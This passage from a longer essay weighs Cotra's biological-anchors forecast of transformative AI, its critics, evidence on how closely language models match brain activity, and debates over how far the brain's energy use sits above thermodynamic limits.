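In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times what the world economy produced that year. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The most anyone would spend on a single training run would reach a billion dollars by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of a large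 country's GDP.

Combining all of this gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's chances for 2036 as 2% on cautious assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on bold ones.

Alexander tried out his own assumptions in her spreadsheet. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and made algorithms improve faster, and the median moved only to about 2065. He found the stability reassuring at first and then suspicious. Some of his changes offset each other, since faster algorithmic improvement brings the date forward while a lower spending limit and a slower fall in hardware prices push it back. Because he made all the changes at once, his test could not show how much the date depended on any one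 assumption.

### A shared resource

Yudkowsky thought the method would fail under any choice of assumptions. He argued in his 2021 dialogue that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Similarly, nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. People can see that this would be absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains use computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, but in his view this ignorance is no reason to expect the two amounts to match.

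He said the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. People have graphed only the first. As knowledge grows, the power required falls, and AI arrives when the rising power of available hardware meets that requirement. The brain provides at most one data point for the power required, and it is for a mind that natural selection built by its own methods.

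Yudkowsky also expected the anchors to give dates that were too late. Neurons fire so slowly that the brain has to do a huge number of operations in parallel. A fast computer can do parallel steps one after another, but slow parallel hardware often cannot speed up a calculation in which each step needs the previous result. He therefore thought a skilled builder should be able to make a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. Researchers also keep looking for methods that need less computation, and he thought that in thirty years they would probably find one that made Cotra's estimate irrelevant.

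Yudkowsky gave his imagined opponents from Open Philanthropy a good answer to this. A new method might need more computation, as deep learning needed far more than Moravec had allowed for. And if the current method cannot produce human-level AI at all, the wait could be longer than Cotra estimated. Yudkowsky himself suspected that networks built exactly like GPT would stop improving at around the level of GPT-4, so his opponents asked how he could also be sure that Cotra's estimate was too late. He conceded part of the point and made two separate claims, that we can learn very little about dates from biological anchors, and that his own view of AI, a "weak inside view" in his sense of the term, implied an earlier date but not a specific one.

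### Moon-sized ships and early aeroplanes

In the passage that Alexander quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an estimate from watts seriously if the evidence for it looked like the evidence for computation. AI performance would have to rise steadily with the energy that machines use for computing. Machines would also have to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's energy use, and begin succeeding at vision and speech as their energy use came within a few powers of ten of the human brain's. Karnofsky thought that computation roughly passed these tests, and that energy matters mainly because it powers computation. This is a fair answer to the charge that the two quantities are equally arbitrary, but it doesn't show how far performance will keep rising steadily with computation.

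Karnofsky also read Cotra's date as a loose upper limit. He reasoned that by the time somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will have done so or found a cheaper way. Yudkowsky objected that brute force might not work no matter how much was spent. Karnofsky thought that something close to brute force probably would work, and he did not expect a different method to have replaced deep learning by 2040. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers on Cold Takes, counts the report's many uncertain assumptions against its reliability.

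Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's side with a parody in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. Since the Moon travels through space, he uses it as his comparison and gives its diameter as 350 kilometres. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. Reaching the Moon's size would take 10.8 doublings, so he predicts the first spaceship in 2052. The Moon is in fact about ten times wider, which would move the date to about 2111, but correcting the diameter doesn't make the forecast any better.

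Computation is relevant to intelligence in a way that length is not relevant to reaching space. Cotra had argued that computation can substitute for knowledge. Someone with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution, and every later insight is a way to get the same result with less computation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's dialogue, added that computing power had grown by many powers of ten while the amount of human research had grown by only a few, and that much of the progress in algorithms came from researchers who had enough hardware to try things. On this view, new methods appear soon after the machines that can run them.

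Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, found a more favourable precedent in the history of flight. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo imagined a debate in the late 1800s about flying machines. An optimist says they will arrive within a few years of engines that match bird muscle in power for their weight. A sceptic replies that people understand little about birds, which can soar for hours without flapping and steer without crashing. Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before looking for data. An assistant then collected figures for historical engines, and the Wright brothers' 1903 engine turned out to have a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle.

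Kokotajlo's main conclusion was that the brain's complexity is hardly any evidence that human-level AI is far off. Evolution makes complicated, efficient designs whether or not a crude one would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so brains had to evolve clever tricks instead. Engineers can simply build something bigger, just as much stronger engines would make even a badly designed aircraft fly. A sceptic therefore has to show that some property of brains is both necessary for AI and hard to reproduce. Kokotajlo thought a sceptic could build a good argument on people's ability to learn from few examples, for instance, but he was not yet convinced by that argument.

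The flight case is weak evidence for the lifetime anchor, as Kokotajlo said. It is a single case, and he picked the variable knowing that aeroplanes had worked, which someone in 1890 could not have known. He wanted a survey of other attempts to build what nature had already built, to see whether flight was typical. Engine power is a good variable because a machine that is too heavy for its engine cannot stay up. Ship length is a bad one because it does not similarly limit whether a ship can travel in space. In both cases, we can judge which comparison to trust from the physics, but not from how closely the machine resembles the natural thing.

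### Why the date was wrong

Yudkowsky's suspicion that GPT-like networks would stall has not held up well. The leading systems are still large neural networks and still improve with more computation, although nobody has tested exactly the design he had in mind, because developers have added new training methods and let models compute for longer before they answer. In his retrospective, Alexander finds no change of method by 2026 as large as those Yudkowsky expected. Yet Yudkowsky was probably right that 2052 was too late, and the main reason lies in the trends Cotra used to convert an amount of computation into a date.

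Alexander took his numbers from a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox was assessing a model by Tom Davidson (2023), who had extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumptions of both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The important quantity is *effective compute*, the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year.

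Before counting better algorithms, the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which happens to be what Cotra had expected from hardware, money and algorithms combined. Algorithms were forecast to improve by 30% a year but improved by 200%, making each FLOP three times as useful every year. This underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from companies running training for longer, which neither forecaster had modelled, and from smaller errors in the same direction.

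GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. Alexander puts the distance from there to human-level AI at about twelve powers of ten, which would make the requirement 10^35. The time needed to cover it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

at 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

at 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the crossing ends in 2042 at the slower rate and in 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later, 2052, because she expected growth to slow. Her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year after 2025, which moves the end of the crossing to about 2049. Crox put the measured numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. This is a little earlier than 2032, probably because the model also includes AI's help with the research.

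Moving the anchor by one power of ten shifts the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster, so an error of one or two powers of ten matters little. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are seventeen powers of ten apart, a difference of 31 years at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster. Alexander concludes that the long argument over anchors hardly mattered, and reports that the result barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The anchors made little difference because Cotra put most of the weight near the middle of that range.

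### A comparison case for algorithms

Cotra had no record of progress towards transformative AI to measure, so she estimated the speed of algorithmic progress by analogy too, mainly with image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and counted the FLOP used. The newest needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

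She then lengthened the 16 months to between two and three years, which was the wrong direction. One reason was that image recognition has a clear benchmark that many researchers try to beat, whereas nobody can work directly on reducing the computing that a transformative model needs when no such model exists yet. She also thought that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both arguments were reasonable, and she acknowledged that she had done very little research on the subject and that others might adjust the other way.

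Her adjustment did not address the fact that AlexNet's level of performance was easy by 2019, which made it an unrepresentative benchmark. Researchers had already found most of the large savings at that level. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report, described the same effect in chess, where the gain from better algorithms is modest when measured at the 1995 standard and practically unlimited at the 2015 standard. A team with about twenty years of better algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship on a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but no practical amount of computing power would have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015.

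The next table gives the dates implied by several of these comparison cases. In the last column, the computation used in training runs grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as it actually did, and only the algorithms vary.

| Comparison case for algorithms | Time to halve the computation | Gain per year | Years to cross twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at the level of 1995 | 3.5 years | 1.2 times | 19 |
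| Cotra's adjusted estimate | 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 18 |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 16 months | 1.7 times | 15 |
| Integer programming, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times | 14 |
| Frontier AI, 2020–2025 | 8 months | 3 times | 12 |

Cotra had cited integer programming, a standard type of planning problem that businesses solve by computer, as supporting evidence. Using the AlexNet figure without her adjustment would have removed about three of the six years of error that algorithms contribute to this calculation. The other three come from the comparison case. Better cases were available in 2020, since Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains in some language and game-playing systems.

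Several critics came close to identifying the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether Cotra's rate meant that someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which seemed plainly false to him. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts and had based the forecast for algorithms on one paper about image classifiers, though he thought the assumption about hardware prices mattered more. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also noted that she had used a single value for this rate instead of a range, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

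### What nobody has tested

There are now six years of data on the growth rates, but almost none on the anchors. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year from 10^23 in 2020, it is about 10^29 in late 2026. Only the lifetime anchor, at 10^24, is lower. If no present system is human-level, that anchor was far too low, as Cotra expected. But if one already is, most of her anchors were too high, and even the lowest neural-network anchor was too high by a factor of a hundred or more.

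Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours and are still not human-level. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a network trained on short examples might still be able to carry out long tasks. At Alexander's own growth rate, effective compute would reach 10^31 only in about 2028, 10^33 in 2030, 10^38 around 2035 and the evolution anchor's 10^41 in 2037 or 2038. These dates assume that growth continues at the same rate. It could slow, because companies cannot go on multiplying their spending every year, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

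## Whether a network built like the brain would think

Most of Cotra's anchors assume that a large enough neural network, given enough training, could do what a brain does. In June 2008, a few months before his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky criticized a cruder form of this idea in his blog post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. The post was aimed at people who expected their program to be intelligent because it was a highly parallel neural network, just like the brain.

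He wrote that the units programmers call neurons resemble real ones about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, while a real one is a living cell that sends out timed electrical pulses. Having real neurons doesn't make an animal clever either, since earthworms have them. His main objection was that no law requires two things that share one property to share another. He compared the reasoning to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground brings rain, and thought people who reasoned this way might as well build a computer shaped like a little person and expect it to get up and walk. He made an exception only for a network as similar to human brains as they are to one another.

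Yudkowsky's model of good design was a computer chip that adds. The chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because of any resemblance between its beads of solder and the beads of an abacus. In binary, the circuit for one column receives two digits and a carry from the previous column. It must output 1 when an odd number of these inputs are 1, and pass on a carry when at least two are. The designer can check all eight combinations of inputs, then chain copies of the circuit to add longer numbers. If the finished chip gives 2 + 2 = 5, the designer can trace the fault. If a brain-like network turns out not to think, its builder has no such fault to trace, because the mistake was to expect the resemblance to produce thinking.

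Yudkowsky therefore challenged AI designers to explain, without mentioning brains, how their program would produce intelligence. He claimed that nobody who failed this test would succeed. In effect, he rejected an argument by analogy and demanded one from first principles.

### The connectionist case

Connectionists had been making the analogy to the brain for decades. They held that intelligence comes from many simple connected units whose connections change with experience, rather than from rules a programmer writes. They also had a better argument, based on the speed of neurons, which have time for only about a hundred consecutive steps in the fraction of a second it takes a person to recognise a face. The brain must therefore do most of this processing in parallel, and a machine that recognises faces might do well to work the same way.

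Some people hoped for much more than this argument could support. The computer scientist Patrick Winston, introducing *Logical vs. Analogical* (1990) by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, described researchers who hoped that systems modelled on neural nets would quickly overtake those that manipulate symbols. Yudkowsky (1998), in the mailing-list post *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied to Emmanuel Charpentier, who had similar hopes. Charpentier thought that because artificial networks were so simple yet so effective at some tasks, one could easily predict that memory, analogy, imagination and intuition would emerge.

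Several readers of the 2008 post called it an attack on a straw man. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Artificial Development, a company that had received millions of dollars for a project of this kind, but granted that many other researchers used networks sensibly. One objector explained the sensible use: the brain does powerful computation with this sort of part, so researchers can play with a few of them and see what problems they solve. This use of the analogy suggests an experiment without predicting its result. Yudkowsky also criticised the connectionists' traditional rivals, writing in the same year that their symbol-manipulating programs would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon.

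### Building without understanding

Networks acquired broad abilities once developers trained them at scale. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text, and the same model can then translate, write programs and work through mathematical problems. Developers chose a design, a training objective and the data, and found out afterwards what the model could do, rather than deriving its abilities from a theory of intelligence.

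Yudkowsky had said more or less that this wouldn't work. In a second post on the subject, in December 2008, he argued that people who want to make progress have to truly understand what they are trying to make, according to a summary by the blogger MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. A reader on the same page objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform other methods. Yudkowsky also listed running the most advanced neural-network algorithms on very powerful computers as a dubious route to AI, which is roughly what developers went on to do.

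He has since conceded that he misjudged how fast and how far networks would progress. In September 2021 he told Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who funds AI safety research, that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected that kind of system to go, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He did not withdraw the argument about resemblance in either remark.

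*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI advanced because people found ways to "grow" it, not because they understood intelligence better. It still maintains that people could understand intelligence in principle. Programmers can explain every part of the chess computer Deep Blue because people wrote its code by hand. No one has a proof for a large language model equivalent to the one for the adding chip.

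### Comparing networks with brains

If networks succeeded because they are like brains, the two should have more in common than the word "neuron". Neuroscientists can look for similarities by giving a person and a network the same story and recording the person's brain activity. At each word, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text so far. The researchers use part of the recordings to fit a formula that predicts brain activity from these numbers, then test it on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Because brain recordings are noisy, many researchers divide the score by a *noise ceiling*, which *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) defines as the highest score that the reliability of the data allows.

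In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way and reported that GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, reached 100% of the ceiling on one set of recordings. The result suggested that the network and the brain were doing much the same thing. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the three sets of recordings, which came from ten, five and five people. They found that the earlier team had assigned sentences to the fitting and testing parts at random, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever they mean. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contained no language, only information about which sentences were close together, and it predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT2-XL.

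When the researchers held out whole passages for testing, the dummy model scored zero and GPT2-XL still scored above it. But simple predictors accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained: the position of a word or sentence, the rate at which words arrived and, for one data set, a fixed list of numbers for each word. Adding GPT2-XL to them improved the prediction in only 3.4% of the small cubes of brain tissue that the scanner measured in the largest data set. This comparison may underestimate how well the network matches the brain. Activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as its meaning builds up, so position can stand in for real language processing. The researchers also stress that most studies with other recordings had divided their data properly.

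One such study gives better evidence of likeness. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in ten epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast, and held out continuous stretches of it for testing. Among models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, larger ones predicted brain activity better, though the improvement levelled off at about 7 billion. Even the small model they tested in detail did markedly better than lists that give each word a fixed set of numbers, so that "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

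Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found no such advantage. They used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince*. A language model predicted activity in similar regions in all three groups, but fixed word lists did slightly better on average. In 46 of 416 regions, the model's context-sensitive layer added predictive information that its own fixed input lacked. The correlations were tiny, averaging at most 0.038 in any large brain network, although they were not corrected for noise. The two studies probably disagree partly because the scanner took one image every two seconds, which blurs several words together, whereas the electrodes followed activity within a single word.

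Researchers also disagree about whether networks and brains process language in the same order. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that successive layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 match successive moments of activity in Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that handles language. Yang and colleagues found no consistent match between a model's layers and the brain's stages of processing. Hong and colleagues found one in their smallest model, but in their largest, most electrodes matched the first quarter of the layers. The largest model still predicted brain activity better than the smallest, even though its layers followed the brain's stages less closely.

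A sharper test asks whether networks represent who did what to whom. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Some pairs used nearly the same words with the roles exchanged, so that in one a cameraman brought equipment to a director and in the other the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses to each pair were, and how similar each model's representations were, then correlated the two. These are the results for the 918 pairs with many words in common:

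| Model | What it represents | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word lists | words only | −0.204 |
| Transformers, average of five | words in context | −0.045 |
| Graph of the sentence | relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate word lists for each role | words and their roles | 0.070 |

The transformers did better than a model that ignores word order and worse than the two models that represent sentence structure explicitly. This doesn't show that transformers cannot tell who did what, since the best model in the table relied on GPT-4, itself a transformer, to label the roles. People's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain measure, so a system could understand the sentences perfectly well and still score low on this test.

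*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) has the most negative result, with none of its 146 comparisons between models and brains passing a stricter set of tests. But each comparison had to pass every test, and few recordings were complete enough for all the tests, so this result adds little to the better studies.

The recordings are evidence that language models and brains carry some of the same information about words and, at least in the electrode data, about their context. They don't show that the two compute in the same way. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against that inference. A model that closely resembles the brain should predict its activity, but less similar models can too.

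### Why the networks succeeded

At the level of single cells, greater likeness to the brain has not brought greater ability, though it should have if the connectionists' analogy were simply right. Projects such as Blue Brain have simulated neurons in enough detail to reproduce the responses of living cells, but none has produced anything like the abilities of a language model, whose units are far cruder.

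Similarity between a network's representations and the brain's is a better reason to expect the network to think. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) made language models worse at matching brain activity, and these models did substantially worse than otherwise similar ones across more than 200 language tasks. However, removing whatever predicts the brain's response to a sentence probably also removes information about the sentence. According to *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data*, earlier attempts to improve networks by tuning them towards brain recordings brought modest gains at best, though this may be partly because most brain data sets are small.

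Training, size and data explain more than wiring does. An untrained network has the same wiring as a trained one but can't write a sentence. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL predicted about brain activity. Hong and colleagues compared four models from one family, all trained on the same text, with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters. The larger models predicted the next word in the podcast better.

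Much of the likeness may even come from the data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlation with brains appears only in models trained on human language. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the brain activity of 94 people playing a decision game, although it had not been trained on brain recordings. A network that learns from what people write and choose will resemble people to some extent, whether or not its designers copied the brain.

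Yudkowsky's June post didn't discuss training, size or data, but the slogan he was attacking didn't mention them either. He could have given training more weight, because he accepted that natural selection can produce a mind without understanding one. Training a network is also a search that improves a system without anyone understanding the result, and it has needed far less computation than the evolution anchor's estimate for natural selection.

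His objection to the inference still stands. Artificial neurons resembled real ones about as much in 1990 as in 2020, so the resemblance can't explain why networks became so much more capable over that period, and nobody could have used it to predict when they would. A commenter on the 2008 post argued that if two things share one property, they are more likely to share others. This is often true, because things frequently resemble each other for a common reason. Others replied that two things can differ in so many ways that, even if they share one property, they are still much more likely to differ than to match.

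Yudkowsky not only rejected the inference but also claimed that builders must understand intelligence, which turned out to be wrong. A later critic compared the builders of neural networks to the Montgolfier brothers, whose balloons flew even though they wrongly thought that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted them. In 2008, an investor who followed Yudkowsky's advice would have avoided the method that worked. An investor who took the brain as a reason to keep experimenting with networks would have backed that method, but couldn't have said whether it would take five years or fifty.

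## How much energy a thinking machine needs

The brain runs on 20 watts, roughly what two LED light bulbs use. That is an obvious starting point for estimating how much power a human-level AI will draw, though we can't use it to predict when such an AI will arrive. The estimate by analogy is 20 watts. How far we should trust it depends on why the brain uses that much. Perhaps any thinking system needs about 20 watts. Or perhaps 20 watts was the lowest natural selection could reach with living cells at 37 degrees Celsius, inside a skull, on the food an ape could find, and an engineer could build a machine that needs far less.

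Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of computation, so people have tried to work out from first principles how much energy a thinking machine needs. Their estimates of the brain's energy use range from about ten times the minimum to tens of millions of times.

### The cheapest possible bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum at IBM in 1961. Suppose that a memory cell holds one *bit*, a 0 or a 1, and a computer erases it by setting it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible microscopic arrangements to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least what the cell lost, and they do so by absorbing heat. Physicists measure the number of arrangements by its logarithm, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant *k*. Halving the number reduces this quantity, the entropy,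 by *k* ln 2. To make up for that, surroundings at temperature *T* must absorb at least this much heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, the *Landauer limit* is therefore:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit

A colder computer has a lower minimum energy use, but refrigerating it doesn't save energy overall. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* explains that the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves. Only a naturally cold place, such as deep space, would provide a net saving.

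The brain's basic event is a signal crossing a synapse, which happens an estimated 10^14 to 10^15 times a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by that rate gives between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-13 joules per event. If each event only erased one bit, the brain would be using roughly 7 million to 70 million times the minimum energy needed to do so.

Yudkowsky gave a smaller gap in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, writing that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He attributed this to the thousands of ions, or charged atoms, that a neuron must pump back across its membrane after each signal. He didn't show his calculation, but his figure would follow if the brain erased about 10^16 bits a second, or between about 13 and 130 bits per synaptic event. He contrasted neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel,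 which may be close to 100% efficient after more than a billion and a half years of evolution. The brain's inefficiency was his second reason, besides the slowness of neurons, for thinking that an engineer could build a more efficient mind than ours.

### Cannell's three corrections

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who runs a market for renting graphics chips, argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit. He thought the simple division leaves out three energy requirements.

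One is reliability, because at the Landauer limit the random motion of atoms disturbs a bit so often that the bit is useless. Cannell calculated that a switch using 0.02 electronvolts, which is about the limit at room temperature, fails 49% of the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts it fails 1% of the time, and a dependable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, or about fifty times the limit.

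Another is precision. A synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, so its output is a quantity, not a yes or no. Cannell assumed that the more precise synapses work to 8 bits, which means distinguishing 256 levels. A synapse represents the level by how many charged particles cross the membrane. Each particle crosses or fails to cross partly by chance, so a total of N particles varies by about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, the variation has to be smaller than 1/256 of the total:

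√N ÷ N < 1/256, so N > 256² ≈ 65,000

Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000 particles per multiplication, each using a little under 0.1 electronvolts. One multiplication therefore takes about 10^-15 joules, and the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.

The last part of the estimate is the energy used by wiring. Cannell treated a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumed that a reliable signal loses about 1 electronvolt at every tile. He multiplied this by an average of 10 bits a second and by the total length of the brain's wiring, which is around a million kilometres by his numbers. The result is about 1 watt.

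Cannell's model implies that synapses and wiring together need at least 1.1 to 2 watts, so a brain that uses 20 watts is only 10 to 18 times above the minimum. Some evidence supports his model. His figure of 100,000 particles matched a published estimate of how many ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event, and his estimate of the energy wires use matched measurements on real chips.

The choice of 8 bits matters a lot because each additional bit of precision quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cited measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits, which by the same formula requires only 1/64 as many particles. He answered that a minority of precise synapses would account for most of the energy. That could be true, but then the match with the ion count supports his model only if those synapses are common enough.

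### Which losses are unavoidable

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a critic who writes as DaemonicSigil replied to all three corrections. On reliability, he distinguished the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy that turns into heat. A machine can use an electronvolt to hold a bit firmly and then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, as an electric car does when it brakes, because only kT ln 2 has to be lost as heat.

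On precision, he pointed out that a machine doesn't have to multiply by counting particles. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them at the Landauer limit uses at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. An ordinary digital circuit would lose more, because it also discards the results of its intermediate steps. But even a multiplier that discards several hundred such results would lose less than about 10 electronvolts at that limit.

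In discussing the energy used by wiring, DaemonicSigil argued that moving a bit does not require erasing it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy that holds each bit. *Reversible* computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical, and he said that hardly anyone was working on them. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This was a large concession, because engineers may find ways around the limits of conventional computers but not around the laws of thermodynamics.

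Other critics thought Cannell's account of wires was wrong even for conventional machines. He had helped fund a prize for checking his work, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) presents the winning arguments. The physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the idea that a signal copies itself from tile to tile. When the voltage at one end of a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises at a realistic speed, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The parts of the wire never hold different values, so nothing has to be overwritten.

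Another winner calculated the losses in a real cable. If someone puts 1 watt of signal into 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable, 94 milliwatts come out at the far end and the other 906 turn into heat. Information theory gives such a cable a capacity of about 160 billion bits a second. The loss for each bit and each millimetre is therefore:

0.906 ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 × 10^5) ≈ 0.06 × 10^-15 joules

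That is about 0.06 femtojoules, while Cannell's lower limit, for signals that need heavy error correction, was 10 femtojoules. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* had already noticed that office network cable seems to use less than this limit too. It carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end, or 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's best defence of his model was that it matched the textbook formula for a cable, but the match was a coincidence that holds only near the voltage of a computer chip. His model implies that a wire needs 1.3 × 10^-10 coulombs of charge per metre for each volt, and a commenter got the same number from the textbook formula, which Cannell thought could hardly be luck. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. At 1 volt, about what a chip uses, the textbook formula gives 65 femtojoules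 per millimetre, close to Cannell's 100. At 0.1 volts, which is nearer to what neurons use, it gives 0.65 femtojoules, about a fifteenth of Cannell's 10.

The organiser, who called his own judgement a layman's, had once given a talk on Cannell's view. By the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. A thick coaxial cable is nothing like a nerve fibre, and the critic who did the calculation accepted that wires on chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but he attributed this to engineering constraints rather than a theoretical minimum. The cable therefore refutes the claim that physics forbids such low-loss wiring, though it does not show that anyone can pack a million kilometres of it into a small space.

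### One law, four answers

The next table applies each calculation to a brain that uses 20 watts and has 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second.

| Calculation | Premise on which it turns | Minimum power | Brain's use as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple division | each synaptic event erases one bit | 0.3 to 3 microwatts | 7 million to 70 million |
| DaemonicSigil | a machine can multiply digitally and lose only the 16 input bits | 5 to 50 microwatts | 400,000 to 4 million |
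| Yudkowsky | pumping ions is avoidable waste | 40 microwatts | 500,000 |
| Cannell | a machine must count particles and lose energy along every wire | 1.1 to 2 watts | 10 to 18 |

Everyone cited here accepts Landauer's result, but their highest and lowest estimates of the minimum energy differ by a factor of more than a million. They disagree about what the brain's work consists of and which ways of doing it an engineer could use, and thermodynamics can't answer either question. Answering them requires knowing what a synapse contributes to thought, and neuroscientists don't know that well enough to say how many bits a synapse must handle.

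Yudkowsky's figure has the same weakness as Cannell's. Pumping ions is a waste only if some other device could do the same job without them, and nobody has built a machine that thinks like a person on a few microwatts, or anything close to it. Yudkowsky's estimate is of how much improvement physics allows, while Cannell's is closer to how much familiar engineering allows. Cannell thought the engineering limit was the one that mattered for the next few decades, since he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI quickly redesigns itself on ordinary hardware.

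### Chips compared with brains

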